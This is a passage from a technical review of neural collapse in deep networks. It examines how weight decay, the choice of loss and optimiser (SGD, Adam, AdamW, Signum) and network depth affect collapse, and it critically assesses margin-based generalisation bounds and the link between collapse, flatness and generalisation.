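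Normalisation is not necessary either. Poggio and Liao expected convergence to a solution of smallest norm when training combines normalisation with weight decay. In the proof of Jacot and colleagues, weight decay alone bounds the norms, because once the penalised loss is below ε₁², the total squared norm of the weights cannot exceed 2ε₁²/λ. In practice, though, Pan and Cao's networks usually collapsed further with batch normalisation than without it.

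Weight decay has a more indirect role here than in the MIT proof. The first theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires only balanced layers and a good fit, and weight decay is one way to balance layers that start unbalanced. Under gradient flow without weight decay, layers that start balanced stay balanced.

### Collapse without balanced layers

Balance is sufficient for NC1 but not necessary. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove NC1 for a three-layer network whose layers do not become balanced. Like the second theorem of Jacot and colleagues, their result concerns training.

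Wu and Mondelli study a network whose first hidden layer is infinitely wide, a setting known as the mean-field regime. Each neuron has incoming weights u and an outgoing vector a, and the features are the average of a σ(u·x) over all neurons, where σ is a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. A linear layer W and a constant factor γ turn the features into scores. They train with the square loss, weight decay and Gaussian noise added to the neurons' weights. Each gradient is computed on the full training set, so there is no mini-batch noise as in SGD.

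The argument is easiest to follow without the noise. At a stationary point, each neuron's outgoing vector satisfies

λa = γWᵀ · (average over the training set of r(x) σ(u·x)),

where r(x) is the vector of residuals. Every a is therefore a combination of the classifier's rows, and so is every feature vector, which leaves no component in the kernel. If the scores also fit the labels, the features of each class coincide. The noise pushes individual vectors a in all directions, but its effect cancels in the average over infinitely many neurons.

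The effect of the noise does not cancel in the balance condition, which compares the average of aaᵀ with WᵀW. At a stationary point, the noise adds the same positive amount to that average in every direction, including those in the kernel, so the layers are unbalanced even though the features have collapsed.

Wu and Mondelli prove that a small loss and a small gradient together imply a small NC1 measure. They also prove that noisy gradient flow reaches both when γ is large enough and the noise and weight decay are small. They do not cover NC2 or NC3.

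They also trained finite networks of this type on two tasks with three classes each. On MNIST with regrouped digits, they kept the last layer fixed at its random start, which by itself prevents balance. A measure of imbalance that is zero for proportional matrices ended between 0.59 and 0.85 in four runs, yet the NC1 measure fell to a low value. For the second task, they trained all layers with noise on features of CIFAR-100 images from a pretrained ResNet-50. The imbalance ended between 0.28 and 0.54, and the features again collapsed.

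### ResNets and transformers

All the networks in these proofs lack skip connections. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers networks with skip connections, but its theorems describe global optima and do not show that training finds one.

The networks use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each example's vector to mean zero and fixed length, and the loss is either cross-entropy or the square loss. For networks with one linear layer in each fully connected block and a constant λ, Súkeník and colleagues prove that all global optima approach full collapse (NC1 to NC3) as the number of blocks L grows. The distance from collapse shrinks roughly like 1/√L.

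Skip connections make this possible because they let a deep network transform its inputs with almost no weight decay penalty. Suppose a network with one unit per layer has to multiply its input by e². If each of L blocks multiplies by 1 + x, a weight of about x = 2/L is enough for large L, and the squared weights add up to about 4/L. With 100 blocks the penalty is about 0.02λ, and it tends to zero as blocks are added. In the general construction, each successive group of blocks moves one training example to its ideal position.

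In the limit, the lower layers add nothing to the penalty, and only the penalty on the last layer and the fixed length of the features remain. This is an unconstrained features model, with a length constraint in place of the penalty on features. Súkeník and colleagues thus give the model a justification it had lacked, at least for optimal solutions of very deep networks. The objection that deep models favour low rank does not apply here either, because a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty.

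The result is weaker for blocks with two linear layers, the usual kind in practical ResNets and transformers. Such a block multiplies by 1 + x², so x has to be about √(2/L), and the sum of the squared weights no longer vanishes with depth. Collapse is then optimal in the limit only if weight decay on all layers except the last shrinks with depth faster than 1/log L. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which the optimum does not collapse when weight decay is constant.

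They also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, for 5,000 epochs with cross-entropy. All three measures of collapse improved with depth, roughly as a power of L, which follows the trend predicted for global optima. Some of the transformers trained on reviews were unstable, and Súkeník and colleagues reported only the runs that converged.

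## Is weight decay necessary, and does it matter how it is applied?

The proofs so far show that weight decay can produce neural collapse. Rangamani and Banburski conclude that homogeneous networks cannot collapse without it, but this is false. Other writers who call weight decay necessary make weaker claims. Some mean that collapsed solutions exist without it but training does not tend to find them. Whether that is true depends on the loss and the starting weights. Others mean that without weight decay, training moves towards collapse too slowly to get there in any real run, and this claim has good experimental support.

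### The impossibility lemma

Rangamani and Banburski prove that, without weight decay, a collapsed network cannot fit its labels exactly under the square loss, so it is not a global minimum. They argue that with weight decay, no global minimum fits the labels exactly, so an inexact fit no longer rules out collapse.

Their calculation assumes one-hot labels, no biases and features whose global mean is zero. A collapsed network then gives every example the score α for its own class and −α/(C−1) for each other class, and its square loss is

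½[(1 − α)² + α²/(C−1)].

The loss is smallest at α = (C−1)/C, where it equals 1/(2C). With ten classes, the best collapsed network has a score of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others, giving a loss of 0.05.

The bound does not need the zero-mean assumption. It arises because the entries of a one-hot label add up to 1, while the scores of a collapsed network without biases add up to zero. With ten classes, the errors on each example (label minus score) therefore add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 0.1, and half of that is 0.05.

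This argument does not depend on weight decay, so the bound also holds when λ is positive. In the earlier ten-class example of the unconstrained features model, the optimum has a square loss of 0.005, excluding the penalties. This is a tenth of the lowest loss that a collapsed network without biases can reach. The classifier vectors at this optimum are parallel to the uncentred class means, so NC3 fails even with weight decay.

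Centring the labels or leaving the bias unpenalised removes the conflict, so a collapsed network can fit every label exactly. The lemma therefore depends on how the labels are coded, and collapse is possible without weight decay.

Without weight decay, collapse is possible but not necessarily likely, because training on the square loss does not change a network that already fits its labels exactly, whether or not it has collapsed.

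### Cross-entropy without weight decay

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so the sum of the scores cannot conflict with the sum of the labels. With this loss, training continues to change the geometry after the network has fitted its data.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, studied the model with free features and no penalty on anything. They proved that the smallest margin, here the smallest gap between the correct score and any wrong score, is at most

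(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C−1)√N),

where H contains the features and N is the number of examples per class. The margin reaches this limit only if W and H are collapsed and have equal norms. By the theorem of Lyu and Li, once the total loss is below log 2, gradient flow can converge in direction only to stationary points of the corresponding margin problem. Collapse is the best of these points, but there are others.

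Four classes with one example each are enough to show this. The four feature vectors lie at the corners of a square, and each classifier vector equals the feature vector of its class. If the squared length of each vector is 2, the correct score is 2, the opposite class scores −2 and the two neighbouring classes score 0. The margin is 2, whereas a collapsed network with the same norms has a margin of 2.67. The gradient at this point is parallel to the weights, so gradient flow lengthens the vectors without changing their directions.

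The square is unstable, however. Moving one pair of opposite corners up, out of the plane, and the other pair down lowers the loss at equal norm. Continuing far enough produces a regular tetrahedron, which is the simplex ETF. Ji and colleagues proved that every point that is not collapsed, or has unequal norms, has such a loss-lowering direction. They concluded that gradient flow finds only collapsed solutions, and that gradient descent and the loss, rather than regularisation, cause collapse.

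A saddle with an escape direction can still delay training for a long time, and a theorem about where gradient flow could end does not describe its path. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) therefore followed the whole path from special starting weights, for cases where the number of classes C is a power of two. They built these weights from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1. From this start, the singular directions of the score matrix never change and only its C − 1 relevant singular values a_i grow. Collapse means these values are all equal.

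For four classes, and in suitable units, the first one obeys

da₁/dt = (2a₁/D) (e^(−2(a₁+a₂)) + e^(−2(a₁+a₃))),

where D is 1 plus the three possible exponentials of this kind. The other two obey the same equation with the indices exchanged. The sums in the exponents are the margins between pairs of classes. If a₁ is smaller than a₂, then a₁ + a₃ is smaller than a₂ + a₃, so a₁ has the larger exponential and grows faster relative to its size. The three values therefore become more equal. Garrod and colleagues proved the general result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shares of the singular values are from equal shares. It falls throughout training, and its limit is zero if every singular value starts above zero. They describe this as the first proof that gradient flow on multiclass cross-entropy reaches collapse with no penalty.

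The same equations show how long collapse can take. Suppose training starts close to the square, with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0.001. The relative growth rate of a₃ is about twice that of the other two, so a₃ is roughly proportional to a₁². It reaches half their size only after they have grown more than 500-fold. Because growth slows exponentially as the margins increase, this takes more than e^1,500 units of time. In a similar example with eight classes, Garrod and colleagues plotted the usual squared distance from collapse. It fell briefly and then rose for the rest of the run, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually goes to zero.

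Such starting points are unusual, since small random weights in a wide network lead almost directly to collapse.

Depth limits the result more seriously. Garrod and colleagues (2026) proved that with L linear layers above the free features, the collapsed direction is unstable until the sum of the singular values exceeds (L−1)(C−1)/(L+1). This threshold is zero for one layer and 3.5 for three layers and eight classes. In the three-layer case, the divergence grows without limit along some paths, whereas with one layer it always fell. In the two-layer ReLU networks with real inputs studied by Min and colleagues, the features of each class collapse only onto a line.

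There is also some evidence from full-size networks that collapse can occur without weight decay. Ji and colleagues trained a ResNet18 without it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all their measures of collapse fell towards zero during training. They plotted the curves against the logarithm of the logarithm of time, which suits a very slow process. A standard ResNet18 also contains batch normalisation, so these runs removed weight decay but not normalisation.

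### What training reaches in practice

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiment on the question. They trained two image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six optimisers. For each combination they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values. This gave 3,888 runs with cross-entropy, each lasting 200 epochs with batches of 128. They analysed the runs that reached 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 in total.

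SGD runs on Fashion-MNIST without weight decay, with an initial learning rate of 0.01, all fitted the training set perfectly within 40 epochs. Two of the runs continued for 2,000 epochs. The lowest values without weight decay were about 0.2 for NC1, 0.55 for NC2 and 0.7 for NC3. With weight decay, the metrics reached about 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 within 200 epochs.

This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of weight decay. Zhao and colleagues chose the result with weight decay as the best of many runs, and that run used λ = 0.05, a hundred times the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used on this dataset. But a tenfold difference in NC1 after a tenth of the training is too large for selection alone to explain.

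The result is consistent with the theorems for cross-entropy, because under gradient flow the weights approach their final direction at a rate of order 1/log t. On 60,000 training images, extending training from 200 to 2,000 epochs raises the number of steps from about 94,000 to about 940,000. If the distance from collapse shrank like the inverse logarithm of the number of steps, the longer training would reduce it by only 17%. Zhao and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out collapse in the limit, and claim only that weight decay is essential in realistic networks over training runs of practical length.

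### The sum of the classifier vectors

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They define a new measure, NC0, as the length of the sum of the classifier vectors, divided by the number of features. The classifier vectors of a collapsed network add up to zero, so its NC0 is zero, but a zero NC0 does not guarantee collapse.

NC0 is easy to follow during training because cross-entropy never changes the sum. The gradient for one classifier vector is

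∂L/∂w_c = average over the batch of (p_c(x) − y_c(x)) h(x),

where p_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c and y_c(x) is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For an example of the first of three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the multipliers of h(x) are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to zero because the probabilities and the label entries both add up to 1. The gradients of the C vectors therefore cancel for every example, whatever the lower layers do. (With the square loss they do not cancel, because the scores need not add up to 1.)

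Under SGD, only weight decay can then change the sum. Decoupled weight decay multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ at each step, regardless of momentum. Coupled weight decay passes through the momentum average, so for small ηλ the sum shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1−β) per step, which is ten times as fast at β = 0.9.

One of the runs can be used to check the formula for decoupled decay. Zhao and colleagues followed the setup of Papyan and colleagues, cutting the learning rate tenfold after one third and two thirds of the epochs. If they used an initial rate of 0.0679 and λ = 0.0005, the formula leaves 31% of the original sum after 200 epochs. The measured NC0 also ended at 31% of its initial value.

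Without weight decay, the sum of the classifier's weight vectors keeps its initial value. This does not rule out collapse, although Zhao and colleagues infer that it does. NC3 compares two matrices after dividing each by its norm, so the sum only has to vanish relative to the size of W. The proof that collapse implies NC0 → 0 omits this division in its last step. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, the weights grow without limit, so a constant sum becomes negligible. This happens in the model of *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, where the singular value corresponding to the sum stays constant while the network collapses.

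Let s be the share of the squared norm of W that lies in the component common to all classes, ‖Σ_c w_c‖²/(C‖W‖²). This component contributes nothing to NC3, so the distance between the normalised W and the normalised class means is at least √(2 − 2√(1−s)). In a randomly initialised classifier for ten classes, s is about 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.32. If the norm of W triples without weight decay, s falls to about 0.011 and the lower bound on the distance falls to about 0.11.

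Zhao and colleagues repeated some measurements with a normalised NC0. In their best runs with weight decay, normalisation hardly changed the curves. Without weight decay, the normalised measure varied steadily with momentum, while NC1 to NC3 were smaller at low momentum. Zhao and colleagues conclude that normalisation makes no difference to their findings. But the two versions of NC0 should differ when training without weight decay, and a constant NC0 is no evidence against collapse in that case.

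### Coupled and decoupled weight decay

The six optimisers are SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and with decoupled weight decay. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. Signum uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step.

Here are the final measures for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST in the setup of Papyan and colleagues. NC3 is the distance between the two normalised matrices, which is 0 at perfect alignment and about 1.41 for unrelated directions.

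| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Signum | Decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Coupled weight decay gave lower values than decoupled weight decay on every measure. For SGD, this is mostly because momentum multiplies coupled weight decay, which makes it stronger. When Zhao and colleagues compared each optimiser's lowest-NC3 run, SGD with decoupled weight decay had the lowest value, 0.10, at λ = 0.05. AdamW's lowest was 0.49, at λ = 5.

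The sign-based case explains why adaptive optimisers are different. Suppose a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of −0.000001, so that following the gradient would increase the weight, and λ is 0.0005. Coupled weight decay adds λw = 0.00005 to the gradient. The total is positive, so the step shrinks the weight by η. Decoupled weight decay uses the sign of the gradient alone, which raises the weight by η, and then shrinks it by only 0.00005η. The gradient raises the weight by η at each step however small it has become, so the weight keeps growing until the decay is also η, which happens when λw = 1, at w = 2,000.

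Zhao and colleagues proved two theorems about this for sign gradient descent, which is Adam with its averaging switched off. They fix the features at a simplex ETF, with one example per class, and train only the classifier, starting from zero. With decoupled weight decay, the gradient has the same signs at every step, and W converges to a matrix with 1/λ on the diagonal and −1/λ everywhere else. Each column sums to −(C−2)/λ, which is nonzero for three or more classes.

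This conclusion still holds with normalisation, unlike the argument about training without weight decay. At the limit, the share s is ((C−2)/C)². For ten classes, s is 0.64, the distance in NC3 is 0.89, and the angle between any two classifier vectors is about 53 degrees instead of 96. None of these values depends on λ. Stronger decoupled weight decay makes the classifier smaller but does not change its direction.

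With coupled weight decay, the diagonal entries a and the off-diagonal entries −b at first grow at the same speed, because only signs count. The gradient on a diagonal entry is C − 1 times as large as on an off-diagonal one. Each entry stops growing when λ times its size matches its gradient, so b stops first and a continues until it is (C−1)b. The columns then add up to zero. Since every step has size η, the entries oscillate around these values, and the theorem needs a learning rate that decays to zero. (The overview table in the paper lists these two results the other way round, but the theorems, the proofs and the experiments agree that the sum vanishes with coupled and not with decoupled weight decay.)

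The theorems cover only the classifier, so the evidence for whole networks is experimental. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and gradually moved it from the decoupled to the coupled term. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly. They also trained networks with Adam and AdamW for 2,000 epochs. The longer training lowered NC1 and NC2 for AdamW at some values of weight decay but hardly changed NC0 and NC3. A ResNet50 on ImageNet also stayed further from full collapse with AdamW than with Adam. Results for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 were less clear. With both optimisers, NC3 first fell and then rose as weight decay increased.

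AdamW can still produce part of neural collapse. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3, NC1 was 0.01 and NC2 was 0.14, level with or better than the best runs of SGD and Adam. The features of each class had contracted and the class means were close to a simplex ETF, but the classifier was not aligned with them. Sakamoto and Sato also observed that the spread within classes shrank in a network they trained with AdamW. The evidence suggests that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay in practice for NC3, but it is much weaker for NC1 and NC2.

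Whether such a network counts as collapsed is partly a matter of convention. Zhao and colleagues cite Harun and colleagues (2025), who reported collapse under AdamW with NC3 values around 0.5. An NC3 distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between the normalised classifier matrix and the matrix of class means.

### Momentum at equal loss

Zhao and colleagues conclude that momentum affects the geometry beyond its effect on the loss. To test whether momentum strengthens collapse only by speeding up training, they compared SGD runs with λ = 0.005 and momentum of 0.7 and 0.9. The two runs ended with almost exactly the same training loss, but the run with momentum 0.9 had clearly lower collapse metrics, which indicates stronger collapse.

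A simpler explanation is that higher momentum gave weight decay more effective training time. In the coupled form, the effective learning rate is η/(1−β), which is 3.3η at β = 0.7 and 10η at β = 0.9. This difference barely changes the loss of a network that already fits its data, but the slow processes that depend on weight decay run three times as fast. At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.005, with the same schedule of learning-rate cuts, the sum of the classifier vectors would fall to about 56% of its initial size with momentum 0.7 and to about 18% with 0.9. Comparing momentum 0.9 at η = 0.001 with no momentum at η = 0.01 would test this explanation, since both have the same effective rate.

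### Too much weight decay

Even if some weight decay speeds up collapse, more does not always help. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured when collapse begins in a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST with Adam and coupled weight decay for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and then with the square loss. Rupa counted collapse as reached when the trace of Σ_W fell below 1% of the trace of Σ_B, and used three random seeds for each setting.

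| Weight decay | Runs that collapsed | Average epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 380 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | – |

Rupa writes that both too little and too much weight decay prevent collapse, but the experiment supports only the claim about too much. The smallest value tested delayed collapse by about 90 epochs but did not prevent it, and the sweep did not include zero.

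The upper limit also depends on the criterion, the network and the optimiser. At λ = 0.0005, the ratio of the traces stalled at about 0.03, which is above the 1% threshold but below the 5% threshold that Rupa used for shallower networks and for some other activation functions. In the same study, a ResNet-20 trained by SGD with λ = 0.001 collapsed on CIFAR-10 for all three seeds.

Within the range that led to collapse, weight decay had a modest effect on timing. After the switch to the square loss, collapse took about 180 epochs at λ = 0.00001 and 97 at λ = 0.0001. In Jacot and colleagues' theorem for plain gradient descent, the balancing phase lasts about 1/(ηλ) steps, which would suggest a tenfold difference. Adam's rescaling may explain why the observed difference was smaller, because it amplifies coupled weight decay wherever the gradient is small. The average feature length at collapse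 was close to 1 at all three values of λ, so λ had little effect on the scale of the features.

The loss mattered more than the amount of weight decay. In a single-seed run, Rupa kept cross-entropy for 600 epochs, with weight decay of λ = 0.0001 throughout. The network passed 99% training accuracy by epoch 20, but the trace ratio never fell below 0.076 and the feature lengths stayed between 11 and 25. Weight decay therefore does not guarantee that a network trained with cross-entropy will collapse in a run of ordinary length.

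## Collapse, margins and generalisation

Neural collapse describes how a network treats its training images, while generalisation is how well it performs on new ones. Papyan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that collapse improves generalisation, but the MIT group concluded that the two are not directly connected.

### Collapse on random labels

The MIT proof assumes that all outputs fall short of their labels in the same way. It does not require a small ρ, a large margin, or labels that are related to the images. Suppose the labels of the CIFAR-10 training set are randomly shuffled. If a network trained with weight decay still fits these labels symmetrically, the proof applies and the network's class means form a simplex ETF. On new images, the network should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* therefore predicts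 neural collapse on fully random labels.

Xu and colleagues report that Papyan's group first confirmed the prediction in preliminary experiments. Zhu and colleagues then published a test in 2021, in which they replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet18s at several widths. They trained the fully connected networks using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The widest networks memorised all the random labels and collapsed, while narrower ones misclassified some training images and collapsed less. They used cross-entropy, so their result supports the prediction for a loss that the MIT proof doesn't cover.

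The 2025 theorem of Súkeník and colleagues on very deep ResNets and transformers assumes little about the data beyond balanced classes and identical inputs having the same label. Data with shuffled labels normally meets both conditions, so the best solution for it is also close to collapse.

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that the presence of collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalises. It suggests looking instead at how well the intermediate layers separate the classes.

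Networks trained on correct labels also show that collapse does not determine test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with three different optimisers, and all of them collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy. They explain that infinitely many networks can give the training images the same collapsed features and still treat other images differently. Collapse could still help generalisation indirectly. Mixon and colleagues argue that if the features generalise, collapse helps the classifier on top of them to generalise too, but this does not explain what makes the features generalise.

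### A bound on the test error

The MIT group looks for the answer in ρ. Their bound on the test error combines ρ with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Give each training input x_n a random sign s_n, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class F is

R(F) = average over the signs of the largest value of |(1/N) Σ s_n f(x_n)| for any f in F.

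Xu and colleagues include an extra factor of 2 in their formal definition but drop it in their proofs. If F can match every pattern of signs with outputs of ±1, its complexity is at least 1. Linear functions with weights of norm at most 1 have much lower complexity. On N orthogonal inputs of length 1, it is exactly 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs.

Now let F contain the networks whose layer norms have a product of at most 1. For two classes and a network that fits its training labels exactly, the test error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

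2(ρ + 1) R(F) + 3 √(log(2(ρ + 1)²/δ) / (2N)).

The proof replaces the count of errors with a "ramp" loss, which is 1 when the label times the output is negative and falls linearly to 0 as that product rises to 1. The ramp loss is never lower than the error count, and it is zero on every training example that the network fits exactly. A standard theorem bounds the average ramp loss on new data by the sum of its training average, twice the complexity of the class, and a term for unlucky samples. The factor ρ comes from homogeneity, because multiplying the allowed norm product by t also multiplies every possible output, and hence the complexity, by t.

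With weight decay, every output falls short of its label by a gap ε, so the average ramp loss on the training set is ε instead of zero. This raises the bound by ε.

For a network with L layers and inputs of length at most 1, R(F) is at most (√(2 L log 2) + 1)/√N. With six layers and 10,000 examples, that is 0.039. If ρ is 500, as in the group's example of a perfect fit, and δ is 0.05, the first term of the bound is 2 · 501 · 0.039, or about 39, and the second is 0.09. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3,900%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Bringing the bound below 100% would require reducing ρ to about 11 or using about 15 million training examples.

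Xu and colleagues mainly use the bound to compare networks. Of two networks with the same architecture that fit the same data, the one with the smaller ρ has the lower bound. Weight decay favours a small ρ, so it should lower the bound. But halving ρ in the example only lowers the bound from 39 to about 20, and we cannot tell from upper bounds that large which network has the lower error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller ρ does not guarantee a smaller error.

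### Why convolutional networks have smaller bounds

The bound is much smaller for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies one small filter w to many patches of its input. Written as a full matrix, the layer has a copy of w in a separate row for each patch, so with P patches its Frobenius norm is √P ‖w‖. The general bound uses this larger norm.

If the patches x₁, …, x_P do not overlap, the large norm is unnecessary. The squared length of the layer's output is

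Σ (w·x_p)² ≤ ‖w‖² Σ ‖x_p‖² = ‖w‖² ‖x‖²,

so the layer can lengthen its input by a factor of at most ‖w‖, however many patches there are. Repeating the argument layer by layer replaces the matrix norms in ρ with filter norms.

Take 64 inputs and six layers, in which each filter covers two neighbouring values and the patches do not overlap. The layers then have 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 patches, and using filter norms makes ρ smaller by a factor of √(32 · 16 · 8 · 4 · 2), or about 181. (Xu and colleagues count twice as many patches in each layer, which gives a factor of about 1,450.)

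For overlapping patches, the bound is only a conjecture, with an extra factor of √(K/(K − O)), where K is the filter size and O the overlap. A filter of size 3 that moves one position at a time has an overlap of 2, so the factor is about 1.7.

The group tested these bounds on two classes of CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes. For their six-layer network, with about 3.5 million weights, the bound was about an order of magnitude too large to be informative. For a three-layer network with non-overlapping patches and about 20,000 weights, it was close to informative. Both comparisons depend on the constant that multiplies ρ/√N. This constant is about 6 for three layers in the general formula, so the smaller network's bound may not be informative. Even so, a bound based on the number of weights would be far looser for the larger network.

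### How well ρ predicts test error

Large differences in ρ do go with differences in test error. Xu and colleagues trained networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% random labels, and averaged ten runs at each level. With more random labels, the networks needed a larger ρ to fit the data and the test error rose, as the bound would suggest. Measures of collapse could not have revealed this pattern, because networks collapse on random labels too.

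With 100% random labels, the network did not converge. Weight decay may be the reason, because in the group's model it leaves a wider gap between outputs and labels when the margins are small. A network that can only reach tiny margins on random labels may therefore be unable to fit them under a weight decay that still lets it fit real labels. If so, the failure doesn't contradict the prediction of collapse, which applies only to networks that nearly fit their labels.

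The results were different when ρ varied only slightly. Xu and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights, trained ten networks at each scale on correct labels, and compared the average test accuracy with 1/ρ, their measure of the margin.

| Weight decay | Initial scales | Slope of test accuracy against 1/ρ | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | −19.0 | 0.94 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 5 | −2.9 | 0.004 | 0.92 |

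With weight decay, networks with larger margins had lower test accuracy, the opposite of what the bound would suggest. Without weight decay, there was no relationship. Xu and colleagues write that margin differences were anticorrelated with test *error*, which would be the expected result, but their regression shows anticorrelation with test accuracy. The regression line for networks trained with weight decay fits only four points, and they call the significance of the effect unclear. An upper bound is compatible with either result, but the experiment shows that ρ is a poor guide when choosing between similar networks.

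### Does low rank help?

Xu and colleagues conjecture that the margin and a second property together may explain generalisation. In the 2022 memo, the second property is the rank of the weight matrices. In the published paper, it is sparsity, as in convolutional networks. They state a theorem that a layer with an n × n weight matrix of rank r contributes √(r/n) to the complexity instead of 1. For rank 9 and width 1,024, that would make the bound about ten times smaller.

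The sketch of the proof is not convincing. The relevant step requires the largest possible length of Wv over all matrices W of Frobenius norm 1, where v is the sum of the layer's inputs with random signs. A rank-one matrix whose rows all point along v reaches the maximum, ‖v‖, so restricting W to low rank does not lower it. The sketch gets a smaller value by assuming that the input is spread evenly over all directions and that W cannot align with it.

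The experimental evidence that low rank improves generalisation is also modest. Galanti and colleagues found that smaller batches gave steadily higher test accuracy as well as lower ranks, although every network fitted its training data perfectly. They nevertheless describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal and not crucial. Even this small effect may have another cause, since smaller batches also mean noisier gradients and more steps per epoch.

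### Collapse on new images

The idea that collapse improves generalisation is ambiguous, because the collapse could be on the training images or on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) separates three claims about NC1 when training continues indefinitely.

- Train collapse: all training images of a class converge to one point, with a different point for each class.
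- Weak test collapse: every new image converges to one of these C points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: every new image converges to the point of its most probable class.

The definitions of strong and weak test collapse require each to hold for training sets of every size. This makes strong test collapse impossible in practice, because a network trained on only ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since extra layers could replace each feature vector with a code for the predicted class. Neither train collapse nor weak test collapse guarantees good predictions. Train collapse is also not necessary for good predictions, since networks trained for less than one pass over the data can predict as well as networks that fit their training set.

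Hui and colleagues then measured the ratio of feature scatter within classes to scatter between class means, on both training and test images. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 with cross-entropy, using SGD with momentum for 80,000 steps. On the training images the ratio usually fell close to zero, although it stayed clearly higher in some runs, such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On the test images it never became negligible.

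The two ratios can move in opposite directions. When ResNet18 was trained on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger training sets gave less scatter on test images but more on training images. Hui and colleagues point out that they stopped each run at a fixed training loss, and that with unlimited training the scatter on training images should vanish for every training set size. They also warn against treating the drop in test scatter as a cause of better accuracy, because any network that classifies new images more reliably must scatter them less.

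### Collapse and new tasks

Full collapse on new images would make the features less useful for other tasks. Suppose a network learns only to separate two groups of five classes each, and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses these features to recover the original ten classes can only guess among the five in each group, which gives 20% accuracy.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet18 to tell animals from vehicles on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They saved the weights at several points in training and used each set as the starting point for learning the individual classes, ten for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. Starting points with more collapse on the training images gave lower accuracy on the new task. But the more collapsed networks had also trained for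 longer, so we can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training on a coarse task from this experiment.

### Flatness as an alternative

A more direct test is to encourage or prevent collapse and see whether generalisation changes. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) did this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* using grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and only later begins to generalise. The delay lets researchers see which properties appear together with generalisation.

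Both collapse and relative flatness appeared at about that time. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Relative flatness also accounts for the size of the weights, because rescaling the layers of a homogeneous network can change its flatness without changing its outputs. Networks that the researchers pushed towards collapse generalised as well as networks in which they prevented it. Networks that they pushed away from flat solutions generalised later, even on architectures and datasets that do not normally show grokking. They also proved that, under classical assumptions, collapse implies relative flatness, which would explain why the two often occur together.

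These results count against explanations of grokking that rely on collapse, such as the one Sakamoto and Sato proposed in the same year. They are also in some tension with the view of Xu and colleagues, who do not believe that flat minima directly affect generalisation because the loss is perfectly flat along the surface of zero-loss solutions. Any network that fits its labels exactly has these flat directions, even if the labels are random, so they cannot distinguish solutions that generalise from those that do not. But relative flatness could still matter, because solutions on the surface can differ in how steeply the loss rises in the other directions.
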